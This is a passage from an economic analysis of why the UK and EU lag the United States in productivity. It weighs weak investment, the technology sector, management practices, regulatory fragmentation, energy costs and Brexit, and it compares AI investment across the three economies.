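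Figures published since August have weakened Du's case. GDP grew by 0.6%, 0.5% and 0.7% in the first three quarters of 2026, its strongest start to a year in almost a decade, excluding the rebound from the pandemic. Over the year to the third quarter, gross value added rose by 2.0% and hours fell by 0.5%, so most of the 2.5% rise in output per hour came from higher output. Du is still right that output is growing no faster than it did in 2016–19. It is growing at about the same rate, and productivity growth has improved only because hours, which were rising then, are now falling.

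## Does a decade of weak investment explain the gap?

The most common explanation for Europe's weak productivity is that it has invested too little. On this account, European companies put off buying equipment after the 2008 financial crisis and governments cut infrastructure spending, so workers now have less capital to work with than Americans do and produce less per hour. If this is right, almost any productive investment would narrow the gap, and AI is only one option. In the Productivity Institute's *Investing for the long-run* (2023), the economists Jagjit Chadha and Tony Venables call low investment "the proximate cause of low productivity" in the UK, but add that it has many causes of its own and that no single reform would be enough.

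Van Reenen and Yang (2024) make the most careful version of the argument in *Cracking the Productivity Code*. They compare the market economies of four countries in the twelve years before and after 2007. The table gives the fall in annual growth between the two periods, in percentage points.

| | Output per hour | TFP | Capital deepening |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 2.1 | 1.2 | 0.73 |
| United States | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.36 |
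| France | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.15 |
| Germany | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.28 |

The UK's productivity slowdown was 0.5 percentage points worse than America's, and capital deepening accounts for almost 0.4 points of that difference. The contribution of capital deepening to growth fell twice as much in the UK as in the United States. TFP growth fell by at least a point in every country. Changes in workers' skills account for the rest of each slowdown. In France and Germany, skills improved faster after 2007, so the declines from TFP and capital deepening add up to more than the total.

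Allas and Zenghelis (2025), in *The UK's capital gap*, look at the amount of capital instead of its growth. They estimate that in 2019 the UK had $128 of non-housing capital per hour worked, compared with an average of $190 in the United States, Germany, France and the Netherlands. To make up this 33% shortfall, the UK would have needed to add £2 trillion to its £4 trillion of capital. *Revealed*, by the London think tank IPPR, puts the shortfall at 38%.

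With a capital share of one third, having 33% less capital per hour would lower output per hour by about 12%, which is most of the 15% productivity gap that Allas and Zenghelis find between the UK and the same four countries. But their estimate of the capital shortfall depends heavily on how they calculate it. Across 16 calculations, it ranged from 12% to 50%, or from £0.5 trillion to £6.2 trillion. By the same arithmetic, that would lower output per hour by 4% to 21%. Most of the variation comes from whether they include housing and which prices they use to convert British capital into dollars.

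### How much each economy invests

The usual measure of investment is gross fixed capital formation, which covers spending by companies, governments and households on lasting assets, including new homes. According to Allas and Zenghelis, investment averaged just under 18% of GDP in the UK between 1993 and 2024, 21% in the United States and 22% in France and Germany. In *AI and growth*, Allas (2026) puts the UK's share at 18.8% over the two years to mid-2026, compared with 18.6% in 2014–19.

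These figures weaken the argument in two ways. The UK has invested little for at least three decades, and the share of GDP it invested in the 2010s was slightly above its long-run average, so it did not suddenly stop investing when productivity growth collapsed. France and Germany also invested a slightly larger share of GDP than the United States but still fell further behind it.

Business investment is where the UK has lost most ground. IPPR reports that companies invest 11.1% of GDP in the UK, 12.0% in Germany, 12.7% in France and 18.2% in Japan, and that Canada is the only G7 country with a lower share than the UK. Estimates of the level vary: the Economics Observatory's *Boosting productivity* has UK business investment falling from around 12% of GDP to 9% over three decades. Oxford Economics' *The UK's Investment Shortfall* (2026), which a group of airport and railway companies and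 other infrastructure investors commissioned, finds that business investment is the only component whose gap with the rest of the G7 has widened since 2000. Japan's high figure makes that gap look larger than the one with Germany or France. Had the UK matched the G7 average in total investment, it would have spent £1.9 trillion more over the period. (The similarity to Allas and Zenghelis's £2 trillion is a coincidence, since some of that extra capital would have worn out by now.)

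Public investment is smaller and has been easy to cut. *The Missing Link*, from the National Institute of Economic and Social Research, puts the UK average this century at about 1% of GDP after subtracting the wear on existing assets. On the Treasury's own measure, which Allas and Zenghelis cite, the government plans to reduce net public investment from 2.7% of GDP in 2024–25 to 2.4% by 2029–30.

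The pattern reverses for intangible investment, where the EU looks weaker than the UK. British investment in intellectual property has held steady at around 4% of GDP, and Oxford Economics finds that the UK's shortfall is in long-lived physical assets, not intangibles. The EU spends 2.2% of GDP on research and development, compared with 3.6% in the United States, according to *Draghi report turns one* by the Brussels think tank ECIPE. The EU set a target of 3% in 2000. After reviewing the evidence, van Ark concludes that Europe's investment gap is more a weakness in intangibles than a shortage of total investment.

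The UK is short of capital in general, while the larger euro-area economies invest as much as the United States but in a different mix. Neither pattern quite fits the claim that Europe stopped investing after 2008.

### What growth accounting attributes to capital

Most published studies attribute the larger part of the slowdown to TFP. *The UK Productivity Slowdown* (Martin, 2025) reviews the British research and updates the calculation with official data. It attributes roughly two thirds of the slowdown in the UK market sector between 1995–2006 and 2010–2019 to TFP and one third to capital deepening. Among 12 advanced economies, most of those whose growth slowed show a split closer to three quarters TFP and one quarter capital deepening.

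Early studies found that weak capital growth explained little of the British slowdown. In 2019 the ONS overhauled its capital estimates and found that capital had grown more slowly around 2009–2013 than it previously thought. Several studies since then have found that weak capital growth explains about a third of the slowdown. But Martin warns that EUKLEMS, the international database behind many comparisons, shows faster growth in UK skills and capital than the ONS does, which makes British TFP growth look worse than it was.

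Capital matters even less for the gap between Europe and the United States. Fernald, Inklaar and Ruzic (2025), in *The Productivity Slowdown in Advanced Economies*, conclude that slower TFP growth was the proximate cause of the slowdown in both the United States and the large European countries, and that counting intangible assets doesn't change this. In an OECD comparison of growth in 2002–08 and 2024, reproduced by Van Ark, the contribution of capital deepening fell less in about two thirds of European economies, including France, Germany and Italy, than in the United States. Europe did worse on the other components of growth. In nine EU countries, TFP growth fell from 0.7% a year in 1996–2007 to 0.2% in 2011–2021. In the United States, it was 0.9% a year in 2017–2024, about as fast as before the crisis.

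Capital explains more of the differences in productivity levels. Van Reenen and Yang calculate that in 2019 output per hour in the market economy was 30% higher in the United States than in the UK, 22% higher in Germany and 14% higher in France. The kinds of capital included in national accounts explain 6, 8 and 5 percentage points of these gaps, or between a fifth and just over a third. Their headline finding, that lower capital explains about half of the UK's shortfall, depends on a wider definition that also counts spending on training, branding and organisation as investment. On that definition, capital and skills together explain 60% of the gap with the United States and more than half of the gaps with France and Germany. The additional intangibles matter most in the comparison with the United States, where they account for about 8 percentage points. Statisticians have to estimate most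 of this spending indirectly.

Van Ark's own regressions support this. Across France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain, investment in physical assets goes with higher productivity but not with faster productivity growth. Faster growth goes with combined investment in two kinds of intangibles, technology (such as software and research) and business organisation. These are correlations in five countries, and van Ark doesn't claim that they show cause and effect. But the finding on physical assets fits a basic result in growth theory, that a country which always invests a small share of its GDP will be poorer than its neighbours but need not grow more slowly.

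Weak investment after the 2008 crisis also cannot explain why productivity growth was weak before the crisis. Inklaar (2020), in *Does Disappointing European Productivity Growth Reflect a Slowing Trend?*, finds that European TFP growth was already low in the years before 2008 and that Europe stopped catching up with the US level of TFP after the mid-1990s. Martin finds that a finance boom hid the early part of the UK slowdown, and that without the boom UK productivity would have stopped growing from mid-2006.

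### Did weak investment cause weak growth, or the reverse?

Companies buy equipment when they expect to sell more. If TFP growth slows for a reason unrelated to investment, output grows more slowly, companies need fewer new machines, and growth in capital per hour slows too. Growth accounting then records weaker capital deepening, even though companies are investing the same share of output as before.

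To see the size of this effect, suppose the capital share is one third, capital grows in line with output, and skills don't change. If TFP grows by 1% a year, output per hour and capital per hour both grow by 1.5%. TFP contributes 1.0 points of the growth in output per hour, and capital deepening contributes 0.5. If TFP growth then falls to zero, output per hour and capital per hour both stop growing. Growth accounting attributes 1.0 points of the 1.5-point slowdown to TFP and 0.5 points to capital, so weak investment appears to explain a third of the slowdown, although the fall in TFP growth caused all of it. Martin finds the same split for the UK.

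Economists can allow for this by comparing capital with output instead of hours. Rearranging the production formula gives

Y/H = A^(1/(1−a)) × (K/Y)^(a/(1−a)) × q

where, as before, Y is output, H hours, K capital, A TFP, q skills and a the capital share. Capital now makes a contribution only when it grows faster or slower than output, and any investment that TFP growth brings about counts as part of TFP's contribution. When Martin repeats his calculation this way, almost all of the UK's slowdown is due to TFP. Van Ark gets a similar result for the nine EU countries, where capital's contribution even rises slightly.

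Van Reenen and Yang tried the same method and found that the UK still stood out. It was the only one of their four countries where capital fell relative to output after the crisis, although the effect was much smaller than in their main results. They also question the method's assumption that TFP reflects technology alone. TFP is a residual, so it may include the benefits of investment that statisticians have missed. Investment can itself raise TFP, most clearly in research, where one company's discoveries help others.

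Some evidence suggests that something other than poor prospects holds back British investment. Low TFP should reduce capital per hour, but over time it should not reduce capital relative to output, because less efficient companies also produce less. Yet Allas and Zenghelis find that the UK produces 22% more output per unit of capital than its peers, and Oxford Economics finds that the UK has the smallest productive capital stock in the G7 relative to GDP. Profit rates on existing capital also seem relatively high, as they should if capital is scarce. In the rearranged formula, the 22% difference would lower UK output per hour by 9 or 10%, still well over half of the 15% gap. This result depends on the central estimate of the capital shortfall. At the bottom of Allas and Zenghelis's range, the capital shortfall is 12%, which is smaller than the shortfall in output, so low TFP could explain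 all of it.

They think the direction of causation matters little to a government, because it has to break the cycle of low capital and low productivity either way. But the right policy seems to depend on the direction. If companies invest little because they have few good projects, subsidising investment will pay for poor ones. If high taxes on business property or slow planning decisions are blocking good projects, removing those obstacles would raise productivity at little cost.

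The Brexit referendum was one cause of weak investment that clearly came from outside the economy. Business investment stagnated after the 2016 vote, and the OBR's *Productivity growth international comparisons* gives the expected effect of uncertainty on investment as a key reason for lowering its productivity forecast that November. But by then UK productivity had been growing slowly for about a decade. In the EU, the evidence fits better with slow growth causing weak investment. Van Ark cites research by Döttling and colleagues (2018), who found that European companies were investing about as much as their profits and market values would predict, and that weak demand after the crisis explained the decline. In the United States, investment fell short of what profits and market values would predict, yet the country was still pulling ahead.

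The OBR also shows that countries where investment recovered less after the crisis tended to be those where productivity recovered less. This pattern would appear whether weak investment held back productivity or weak productivity held back investment, so it doesn't show which caused the other.

### The revised UK record

The ONS's revision added 0.5 percentage points a year to UK productivity growth for 2007–2019 without any rise in investment. Some of that increase will still appear in the growth accounts as capital deepening, because dividing the same capital stock by fewer hours gives more capital per hour. If hours grew 0.5 points a year more slowly than the old figures showed, capital per hour grew 0.5 points a year faster. With a capital share of one third, about 0.17 points of the extra productivity growth count as capital deepening and the other 0.33 as TFP.

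Applying this revision to Van Reenen and Yang's results would shrink the UK's slowdown from 2.1 points to about 1.6, the same as America's. Capital's part falls from 0.73 points to about 0.56 and TFP's from 1.2 to about 0.9. Capital still explains roughly a third of the slowdown, more than in the other three countries, but the slowdown is no longer unusually large. These figures are rough because they assume that the revision for the market sector matches the one for the whole economy and that growth before 2007 stays the same. Van Reenen and Yang also used OECD estimates of hours, which already corrected for part of the problem in levels, although they found that this made little difference to growth.

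Revisions have changed the estimated size of the slowdown before. Martin compared 13 annual sets of UK data published between 2012 and 2024 and found that the estimated fall in growth ranged from 1.4 to 2.9 percentage points.

The UK's new position in the G7 weakens the case that low investment explains its productivity growth. British productivity grew faster than that of France or Germany between 2007 and 2019, even though the UK invested about four points of GDP less each year. The case that low investment explains the UK's level of productivity is now slightly stronger. The UK's productivity gap with France and Germany now appears to have opened before the financial crisis, as one would expect if decades of low investment had caused it. Allas and Zenghelis's estimate of the capital gap should also still hold, because they used OECD hours rather than the survey-based hours that the ONS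 has replaced.

### How much would more investment add?

Suppose the UK raised investment permanently from 18.8% of GDP to 22%, the average in France and Germany. In the standard growth model, named after the economist Robert Solow, capital builds up until investment only just covers depreciation and keeps capital growing in line with output. At that point the ratio of capital to output is

K/Y = s / (d + g)

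where s is the share of GDP invested, d is the rate of depreciation and g is the growth rate of output. Raising s from 18.8% to 22% raises K/Y by 17%. With a capital share of one third, the exponent on K/Y in the rearranged formula is one half, so output per hour rises by the square root of 1.17, or about 8%. In terms of hours, each hour eventually has 27% more capital behind it.

The increase would take decades. If capital depreciates by 5% a year and output grows by 1.5%, output per hour would be about 3% higher after ten years and 5% higher after twenty. That adds roughly 0.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth in the first decade and less in each later decade. Eventually growth returns to its old rate, but output per hour remains higher than it would otherwise have been.

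The calculation assumes that the extra spending is as productive as existing capital, that the mix of assets stays the same, and that higher investment has no effect on TFP. The gain would be smaller if new projects are less productive than old ones, and larger if some of the spending goes on research that other companies can use. The long-run gain also depends on the capital share, rising from 5% with a share of 0.25 to 11% with a share of 0.4.

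On van Ark's figures, US output per hour is 31% higher than the UK's, so an 8% gain would close about a quarter of the gap with the United States. It would close a little over half of the 14% gap with France and two fifths of the 20% gap with Germany. The UK would have to invest another 3.2% of GDP each year, more than £80 billion. Unless the money came from abroad, British households and public services would have to consume less at first. On the assumptions above, consumption would take about 16 years to return to the path it would otherwise have followed.

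Other estimates are similar or lower. Allas and Zenghelis cite a calculation by Brandily and colleagues (2023) that UK GDP would be nearly 4% higher today if private investment had matched the average of France, Germany and the United States since 2008. For comparison, a slowdown of 1.0 to 1.5 percentage points a year leaves productivity 11–17% below its earlier path after twelve years. In an Oxford Economics simulation, gradually raising business investment to the G7 average by 2040 made GDP 1.7% higher in that year. The companies that paid for the study would benefit from policies that encourage infrastructure investment, which makes such a modest result more believable. Allas and Zenghelis estimate that closing the whole capital gap would take about a century if the UK invested an extra 4% of GDP each year, and that closing it in two decades would require investing more than 28% of GDP.

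### The Draghi target

The EU's investment target is even more ambitious. Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, called for an extra €750–800 billion of investment a year in his 2024 report on European competitiveness for the European Commission. Hammond writes in *EU yet to fully commit to Draghi's landmark report* that the upper figure is about 4.5% of the EU's GDP and would raise investment to a share of GDP not seen since the 1970s.

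If the EU starts from about 22%, as France and Germany do, the same model implies that output per hour would eventually be about 10% higher. Euro area output per hour would need to rise by 26% to match the United States. Even 10% is probably too optimistic, because much of the money is meant for defence and the green transition. A tank adds nothing to what companies can produce, and a wind farm that replaces a gas plant may generate no more electricity than the plant did. Both may be worth paying for, but they narrow the productivity gap less than the model's average investment does. Martin suspects that rapid decarbonisation has already held down measured productivity in the UK.

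The estimated need has since grown. In a September 2025 speech, included in the Groupe d'études géopolitiques' *Mario Draghi in Brussels* (2025), Draghi said that the European Central Bank now put it at nearly €1,200 billion a year for 2025–31. Governments would have to provide 43% of this (about €510 billion), up from 24% of the earlier total, mainly because of defence. Draghi had also proposed regular joint borrowing by EU countries, but Euronews (2025) reported that fiscally conservative governments still opposed it.

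Several organisations track how much of the Draghi report the EU has implemented. The European Policy Innovation Council found that by July 2026 the EU had fully implemented 15.7% of 383 recommendations, and 41.3% fully or in part, according to Xinhua's *Europe's drive for competitiveness gets tougher two years after Draghi report* (2026). The share fully implemented rose by 3.9 percentage points between September 2025 and January 2026, but by only 0.6 points in the next six months. The Joint European Disruptive Initiative puts implementation at 26%, according to Euronews' *EU falls short on Draghi reform agenda, new report shows* (2026), and Institut Montaigne's *Implementing the Draghi Report* (2026) puts it at 30% of more than 560 recommendations. The figures differ partly because the trackers divide the report into different numbers of recommendations.

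All three count policies, not spending, so a high score would not prove that investment had risen. Spending has clearly risen in defence, where EU countries expect to spend €454 billion in 2026, €36 billion more than in 2025, according to Xinhua. In *The Draghi report, two years on*, a Bank of Spain article, Díez Catalán (2026) observes that reforms have advanced where governments share a sense of urgency, and not necessarily where they would do most good. In September 2026 Kyriakos Pierrakakis, who chairs the meetings of euro-area finance ministers, still cited Draghi's figure of €800 billion a year for the additional investment Europe needs (The Brussels Times, *EU faces €800b investment gap as banking reform stalls, warns Eurogroup leader*, 2026).

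## What else explains the gap?

Growth accounting attributes most of Europe's shortfall to TFP, but it can't explain why TFP grew slowly. *Understanding the EU US Gap* (2025), a study on the website of the Swedish employers' organisation Industriarbetsgivarna, finds eleven explanations in the research literature and treats them as complementary. Most of the debate concerns the American technology sector, the slow adoption of computers in other industries, obstacles to European companies growing or changing, and shocks particular to Europe, such as the loss of Russian gas. These causes overlap, so the shares of the gap that different studies assign to them can't be added up.

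### The American technology sector

The simplest explanation is that the United States has a large technology industry with very fast productivity growth, Europe has a small one with slower growth, and the two economies otherwise perform alike. Draghi takes roughly this position in the European Commission's *The future of European competitiveness* (2024). He finds that, outside computer and electronics manufacturing and the information and communication industries, output per hour grew by 0.8% a year in the United States and 0.6% in ten EU countries from 2000 to 2019. If the overall gap was close to the 0.7 percentage points a year that the OECD finds for 1995–2024, these industries account for about 70% of it.

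Draghi goes further and treats the remaining 0.2 points as close to zero, because productivity in the EU as a whole grew 0.2 to 0.3 points faster than in the ten countries. This step is weak because the countries that raise the EU average, such as Poland, are growing quickly from a low base. Their growth is little evidence that French or German companies outside technology are keeping up with American ones.

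*Mid-Tech Europe?* (Nikolov, Simons and colleagues, 2026), a later and fuller analysis of TFP by the economists behind Draghi's figures, finds that the American lead between 2000 and 2019 came mainly from IT services and computer manufacturing. TFP in these industries grew faster in the United States, where they also made up a larger share of the economy. Europe did better in a few industries, including cars and other transport equipment after the financial crisis. ECIPE cites European Central Bank research in which productivity in information and communication technology rose by more than 320% in the United States between 1996 and 2017 (roughly 7% a year) and by about 80% in the EU (roughly 3% a year).

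Research spending helps to explain why Europe has so few large technology companies. In the 2000s the three American companies that spent most on research made cars and medicines. By the 2010s the top three made software and hardware, and by the 2020s they were digital companies. In Europe, carmakers dominated throughout. The Brussels research centre CERRE (2025) also finds that private research in the EU is concentrated in medium-technology industries such as cars and chemicals, and that each euro spent on research brings a smaller gain in productivity. Economists call this the "middle technology trap".

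The main objection is that technology explains much less of the gap in recent years. Van Ark compares 57 industries in the market sector, where output per hour grew by 2.4% a year in the United States and 0.3% in the euro area between 2018 and 2025. The table groups his results, and the last row is what remains after subtracting the first two.

| Industries | Share of US output | Share of euro-area output | Share of the growth gap |
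|---|---|---|---|
| Makers of digital goods and services | 12% | 8% | over a third |
| Trade, professional and administrative services | 34–36% | 34–36% | almost 40% |
| All other market industries | about 53% | about 57% | about a quarter |

Van Ark also calculates that if the euro area had the American mix of industries, but each industry's growth rate stayed the same, this would add only 0.4 points a year. About 80% of the gap comes from faster American growth within the same industries. He concludes that Europe should concentrate on spreading new technology instead of copying America's industrial structure.

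His 80% figure also includes technology companies. Output per hour in computer programming, consultancy and information services grew by 10.3% a year in the United States and 1.5% in the euro area, and this difference accounts for about a fifth of the gap. It counts as growth within an industry, but helping shops and law firms use more software would not remove it. Some of the difference may come from measurement, since American statisticians adjust more for falling software prices.

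The two accounts mostly cover different years. Draghi's data end in 2019, and in their last six years productivity outside technology grew faster in the EU than in the United States. According to Industriarbetsgivarna, the gap has widened in most sectors since 2019, particularly in business services and in information and communication. So the technology sector explains the gap well up to 2019 but only partly since then.

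Two other estimates are less useful than they look. In *AI can still be a headwind for the EU economy*, published by Encompass, Jonathan Dupont and Rafi Pollack-Joyce attribute only about a fifth of the gap in productivity levels to 13 American technology giants, but their estimate leaves out all smaller companies and they do not show how they reached it. In the Atlantic Council's *To bridge the transatlantic productivity divide, Europe needs structural reforms—and AI*, Hung Tran writes that without IT and AI the American economy would have grown by 1.65% in 2025, about the same as the EU's 1.6%, but he removes technology only from the American figure.

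### The computer boom and the companies that used it best

Computers became much cheaper and more powerful in the 1990s, and American and European companies could buy them at similar prices. Yet American growth in output per hour rose from 1.3% a year in 1980–1995 to 2.2% in 1995–2006, while European growth fell from 2.3% to 1.4%. Van Ark, O'Mahoney and Timmer (2008), in *The Productivity Gap between Europe and the United States*, attribute the divergence to the knowledge economy emerging more slowly in Europe.

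Much of the difference arose in industries that bought computers. Productivity growth accelerated by similar amounts in European and American computer manufacturing, but Europe fell far short of the American gains in wholesale, retail and finance. *The EU-US total factor productivity gap* (2008), a European Commission paper, likewise traces most of the difference in TFP growth to a handful of services, but also to computer manufacturing. Both findings on computer manufacturing can be right, because an equal acceleration adds more to a country's growth where the industry is larger.

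Retailing shows how the gains came about. A shop that records every sale electronically can reorder goods as customers buy them, so it needs less storage and throws less away. But to do this, it has to change how it orders, staffs its shelves and decides what to sell. American banks went through a similar change in the 1980s. Cash machines took over much of the tellers' work, and computers let the remaining staff sell loans and insurance on the branch floor. Regional managers could monitor branches from a distance, so the banks removed many branch managers.

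If computers cost about the same everywhere, American companies may have gained more from them because the US had a bigger market and lighter regulation, or because of how the companies were run. Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen (2012), in *Americans Do IT Better*, separated these explanations by studying American-owned companies in Europe. These companies faced European customers, workers and laws, so any remaining advantage probably came from the companies themselves.

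Their first dataset covered more than 11,000 workplaces in the UK between 1995 and 2003, excluding finance. American companies owned about 8% of them and other multinationals 31%. Comparing these two groups matters because companies that expand abroad tend to be unusually good. After allowing for differences in equipment, materials and size, they found that a workplace with 10% more IT capital per employee produced 0.63% more per employee if its owner was American and 0.46% more if it belonged to another multinational. In industries that used computers heavily, such as retail and business services, the figures were about 0.75% and 0.36%. In other industries, the difference between the two groups was too small to distinguish from chance.

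Another test compared workplaces before and after takeovers. Before the takeover, workplaces bought by American companies got no more from their computers than those bought by other multinationals, but afterwards they got more. This makes it less likely that American companies simply picked the best workplaces, though the sample was small and the difference was only marginally significant.

To find out what the American owners did differently, Bloom and colleagues interviewed managers in seven European countries and scored how their companies hired, promoted and rewarded people and dealt with poor performers. The managers didn't know the interviewers were scoring them. American subsidiaries scored higher than those of other countries, and companies with higher scores got more from their computers. When the researchers accounted for management, the extra return American companies earned on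 computers fell by more than half and was no longer statistically significant.

That makes management a strong explanation for returns on computers, but a weaker one for how many computers companies had. American subsidiaries also used more computers per employee, and management accounted for only about a sixth of that difference. Bick and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they say that management explains most of both. The study also didn't randomly assign management styles, so companies that managed people well may have had other advantages that the interviews missed. And a finding about 720 companies doesn't show how much of the gap between whole economies management explains.

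Inklaar, Timmer and van Ark (2008), in *Market services productivity across Europe and the US*, found no evidence that industries with faster growth in IT use gained extra efficiency through spillovers. This fits the management study, in which the gain depended on how a company used its computers.

Europe did eventually get some of these gains. Wholesale and retail made one of the largest contributions to EU TFP growth in 2013–2019, while their contribution in the United States was shrinking. Draghi's European Commission report attributes this to online retailing, better stock control and digital payments, which American companies had introduced in the previous decade. Some of the growth was also a rebound from the recession. The lesson for AI is that Europe can benefit from a technology it did not invent, but a ten-year delay is enough to open a large gap.

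### Obstacles to growing and changing

American and European companies start out at similar sizes, but the American ones grow much more. Van Ark cites International Monetary Fund research in which European companies at least 25 years old average about 10 employees, and American ones about 70. Large companies can spread the fixed cost of new software over more sales, so an economy where few companies grow will be slow to adopt it.

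One reason is the EU's fragmented market. The EU has a single market in principle, but a company expanding from Spain to Germany still meets different tax rules, company law and regulators. The European Commission report counts about 100 EU laws on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks, and cites an estimate that the remaining trade barriers cost the EU around 10% of its potential GDP. ECIPE (2025) finds that restrictive regulation, digital or otherwise, directly limits companies' adoption of digital technology.

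Venture capital, which funds young companies in exchange for shares, is also scarcer in the EU than in the United States. Between 2014 and 2023, investors put €89 billion of it into EU companies and more than €1,000 billion into American ones. Of 147 start-ups founded in Europe between 2008 and 2021 that reached a value of $1 billion, 40 moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States. Draghi argues that investors offer less partly because a company confined to one national market has less room to grow. This suggests that subsidising venture capital would achieve little while the European market stays divided.

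High restructuring costs make risky projects less attractive than safe ones. Suppose a project costs €10 million and has a one in five chance of earning €60 million. Its expected profit is €2 million. If failure also means €3 million in redundancy payments, the expected cost of those payments is €2.4 million, and the project is no longer worthwhile. For a safer project with the same expected profit and a one in ten chance of failure, the payments reduce expected profit by only €0.3 million. High redundancy costs therefore push companies towards mature technologies, where failure is rare, which may help to explain why European research spending remains concentrated in cars.

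The strongest argument against all these explanations is that the obstacles are old. National markets were more divided before the EU launched its single market in 1993, yet Europe was catching up with the United States then. Old obstacles can explain a new gap only if they do more harm now than they used to. Van Ark thinks they do, because digital products often cost a lot to develop and very little to copy, so companies gain more from a large home market than they once did. This is plausible, but it means that the argument about obstacles depends on the one about technology.

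The obstacles also don't explain differences within Europe. Denmark trades under the same EU rules as Italy but produces about 50% more per hour. Inklaar and colleagues found that making it easier for new companies to enter a market raised productivity in telecommunications but not in other services. Weak companies trail the leaders across rich countries, not only in Europe. Tran cites OECD figures for rich countries as a group in which productivity grows by 3.5% a year in the leading companies and 0.5% in the rest.

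### Energy, Brexit and planning

Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russian pipeline gas made up about 45% of the EU's gas imports. By 2024 European companies were paying two to three times as much as American ones for electricity and four to five times as much for gas. According to the European Commission report, the EU has missed out on more than a year of GDP growth because it lost this gas.

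Higher gas prices don't directly lower output per hour, because statisticians remove the effect of price changes. They can lower it indirectly if a chemical plant cuts production but keeps most of its staff, or if a company delays buying machines that use a lot of power. But energy prices are unlikely to be a main cause of the productivity gap, which opened in the mid-1990s, when Europe's energy was relatively cheap. Even since 2018, about three quarters of the growth gap has come from digital industries and from trade, professional and administrative services, few of which use much energy. Expensive energy may still have hurt these industries by leaving households with less to spend.

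Brexit could lower UK productivity by making trade harder, weakening competition and discouraging investment. From 2020 the OBR's forecasts assumed that the new trading relationship would eventually leave productivity about 4% lower than if the UK had stayed in the EU. On van Ark's figures, American output per hour is 31% higher than Britain's, so reversing a loss of that size would close roughly an eighth of the gap. Most of the gap predates the 2016 referendum. The ONS's revised figures show UK output per hour growing by 8.8% between 2019 and the third quarter of 2026, while van Ark's data show euro area output per hour rising by only about 2.5% between 2018 and 2025. The UK might have grown faster still without Brexit, but other influences must have been stronger than Brexit's effect.

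The British planning system, in which most building needs permission from a local authority, dates from 1947. It can delay laboratories, power lines and railways, and it restricts house building, which makes it expensive for workers to move to cities where they would produce more. This fits the evidence that the UK is particularly short of long-lived physical assets. But the system was also in place when UK productivity was growing quickly, so planning is a better explanation for the low level of productivity than for the slowdown after 2007.

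### Links to investment and to AI

Each of these causes also reduces investment, so studies that attribute the gap to low investment and studies that attribute it to something else may be describing the same problem. The Draghi report traces the EU's shortfall in productive investment mainly to computer equipment, software, databases and intellectual property, the assets technology companies buy most. In 2021, EU companies spent about €270 billion less on research and innovation than they would have at the American share of GDP, largely because the American technology sector invests so much. Fragmented markets lower the sales a company can expect from a new product, and uncertainty over Brexit led British companies to delay investment. If these causes remain, extra investment would probably go into the same mature industries as before and might raise productivity less than the average return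 on capital suggests.

AI seems likely to widen the part of the gap that comes from the technology sector. About 70% of the foundation models (the large AI systems that other products are built on) developed between 2017 and 2024 came from the United States. Three American companies held more than 65% of the European cloud computing market, while the largest European provider had 2%. Europeans who use AI will often buy it from American companies, whose growth counts in the American figures.

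The outlook is better for industries that only use technology. An employee can start using a chatbot without waiting for the company to install new equipment, which could shorten the delay that followed the computer boom. But the larger gains in the 1990s came when companies reorganised, and AI does not remove the obstacles to reorganising. Van Ark cites two studies from 2026 that link stricter employment protection to lower AI adoption, because companies that must spend more on restructuring need a larger gain to justify it. Adoption is also lower among smaller companies, at 7% of small and medium-sized businesses in the EU in 2023, compared with 30% of large ones. AI might help small companies by making it cheaper to translate documents and comply with several countries' rules, but those rules would still differ.

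AI won't reverse Brexit or replace Russian gas, and it may make high energy costs a bigger problem. Data centres use a lot of electricity, so high prices give companies a reason to build them elsewhere, and those built in Europe add to demand on its grids. Data centres in the UK also need planning permission.

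## How much do the UK, the EU and the United States invest in AI?

Relative to GDP, the EU attracts about 5% as much private investment in AI as the United States, and it has about 5% as many AI chips per person, according to the European Policy Innovation Council's *AI Competitiveness Tracker* (2026). These measures are fairly narrow, covering the money that private AI companies raise from investors and the machines inside data centres. Europe is much closer to the United States on some broader measures.

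| Measure | EU, % of US level | UK, % of US level |
|---|---|---|
| Private investment in AI companies, relative to GDP, 2025 | 5–8 | 16 |
| Venture capital for AI companies, relative to GDP, 2025 | 12 | 54 |
| AI chips per person, 2026 | 5 | 8 |
| Data-centre capacity per person, 2025 | 23 | no figure |

The UK column, the 8% and the 23% are calculated from published totals, assuming 2025 GDP of about $31 trillion in the United States, $21 trillion in the EU and $4 trillion in the UK.

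### Money raised by AI companies

Totals from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by a Stanford University institute, match the 5% figure for private investment. In 2025 private AI companies raised $285.9 billion in the United States, $5.9 billion in the UK, $4.4 billion in France and $3.9 billion in Germany. These totals cover investments such as venture capital and private equity in companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013.

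Stanford's ranking of the top 15 countries for AI investment includes only four EU members, which raised $10.4 billion between them. That is 0.05% of the EU's GDP, compared with 0.9% in the United States. The tracker probably puts the EU at "at least" 5% of the American level because the other 23 members must have raised something too. Europe as a whole, including the UK, raised $20.9 billion. Even if all the investment outside the UK went to EU companies, the EU would reach only 8% of the American level as a share of GDP.

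Most of this gap opened in a single year. Between 2024 and 2025, private AI investment rose by 160% in the United States and by 7% in Europe, so Europe's total went from about 18% of the US total to 7% in dollar terms. A few very large deals contributed a lot to this change. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, raised $40 billion in one round, almost twice what all of Europe's AI companies raised in 2025.

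The gap is less extreme in venture capital. The OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* finds that AI companies received $194 billion in the United States, $15.8 billion in the EU and $13.8 billion in the UK. Relative to GDP, the UK received more than half as much as the United States, but would have received only about 28% as much without three deals that made up about half of the British total. British investors also put more into AI companies around the world ($20.7 billion) than British AI companies received from all sources. A general shortage of money for AI is therefore unlikely to be holding British start-ups back.

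These estimates are rough. Stanford's total is less than half the OECD's for the UK but almost 50% higher for the United States. For generative AI alone, Stanford counts $171 billion worldwide and the OECD $35 billion. They use different commercial databases, and the OECD identifies AI companies partly by automatically searching their descriptions for keywords. A company that sells accounting software with an AI feature might count as an AI company in one database but not the other.

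A more serious problem is that neither count includes what large listed companies spend on their own projects. Our World in Data's *Annual private investment in artificial intelligence (estimated)* (2025) warns that a similar series leaves out "Big Tech". Yet these companies are doing most of the building. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, adds up the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, which the industry calls hyperscalers. Together the five companies spent about $97 billion in 2020. By 2025 the annual total had passed $400 billion, and analysts expect it to exceed $800 billion in 2026.

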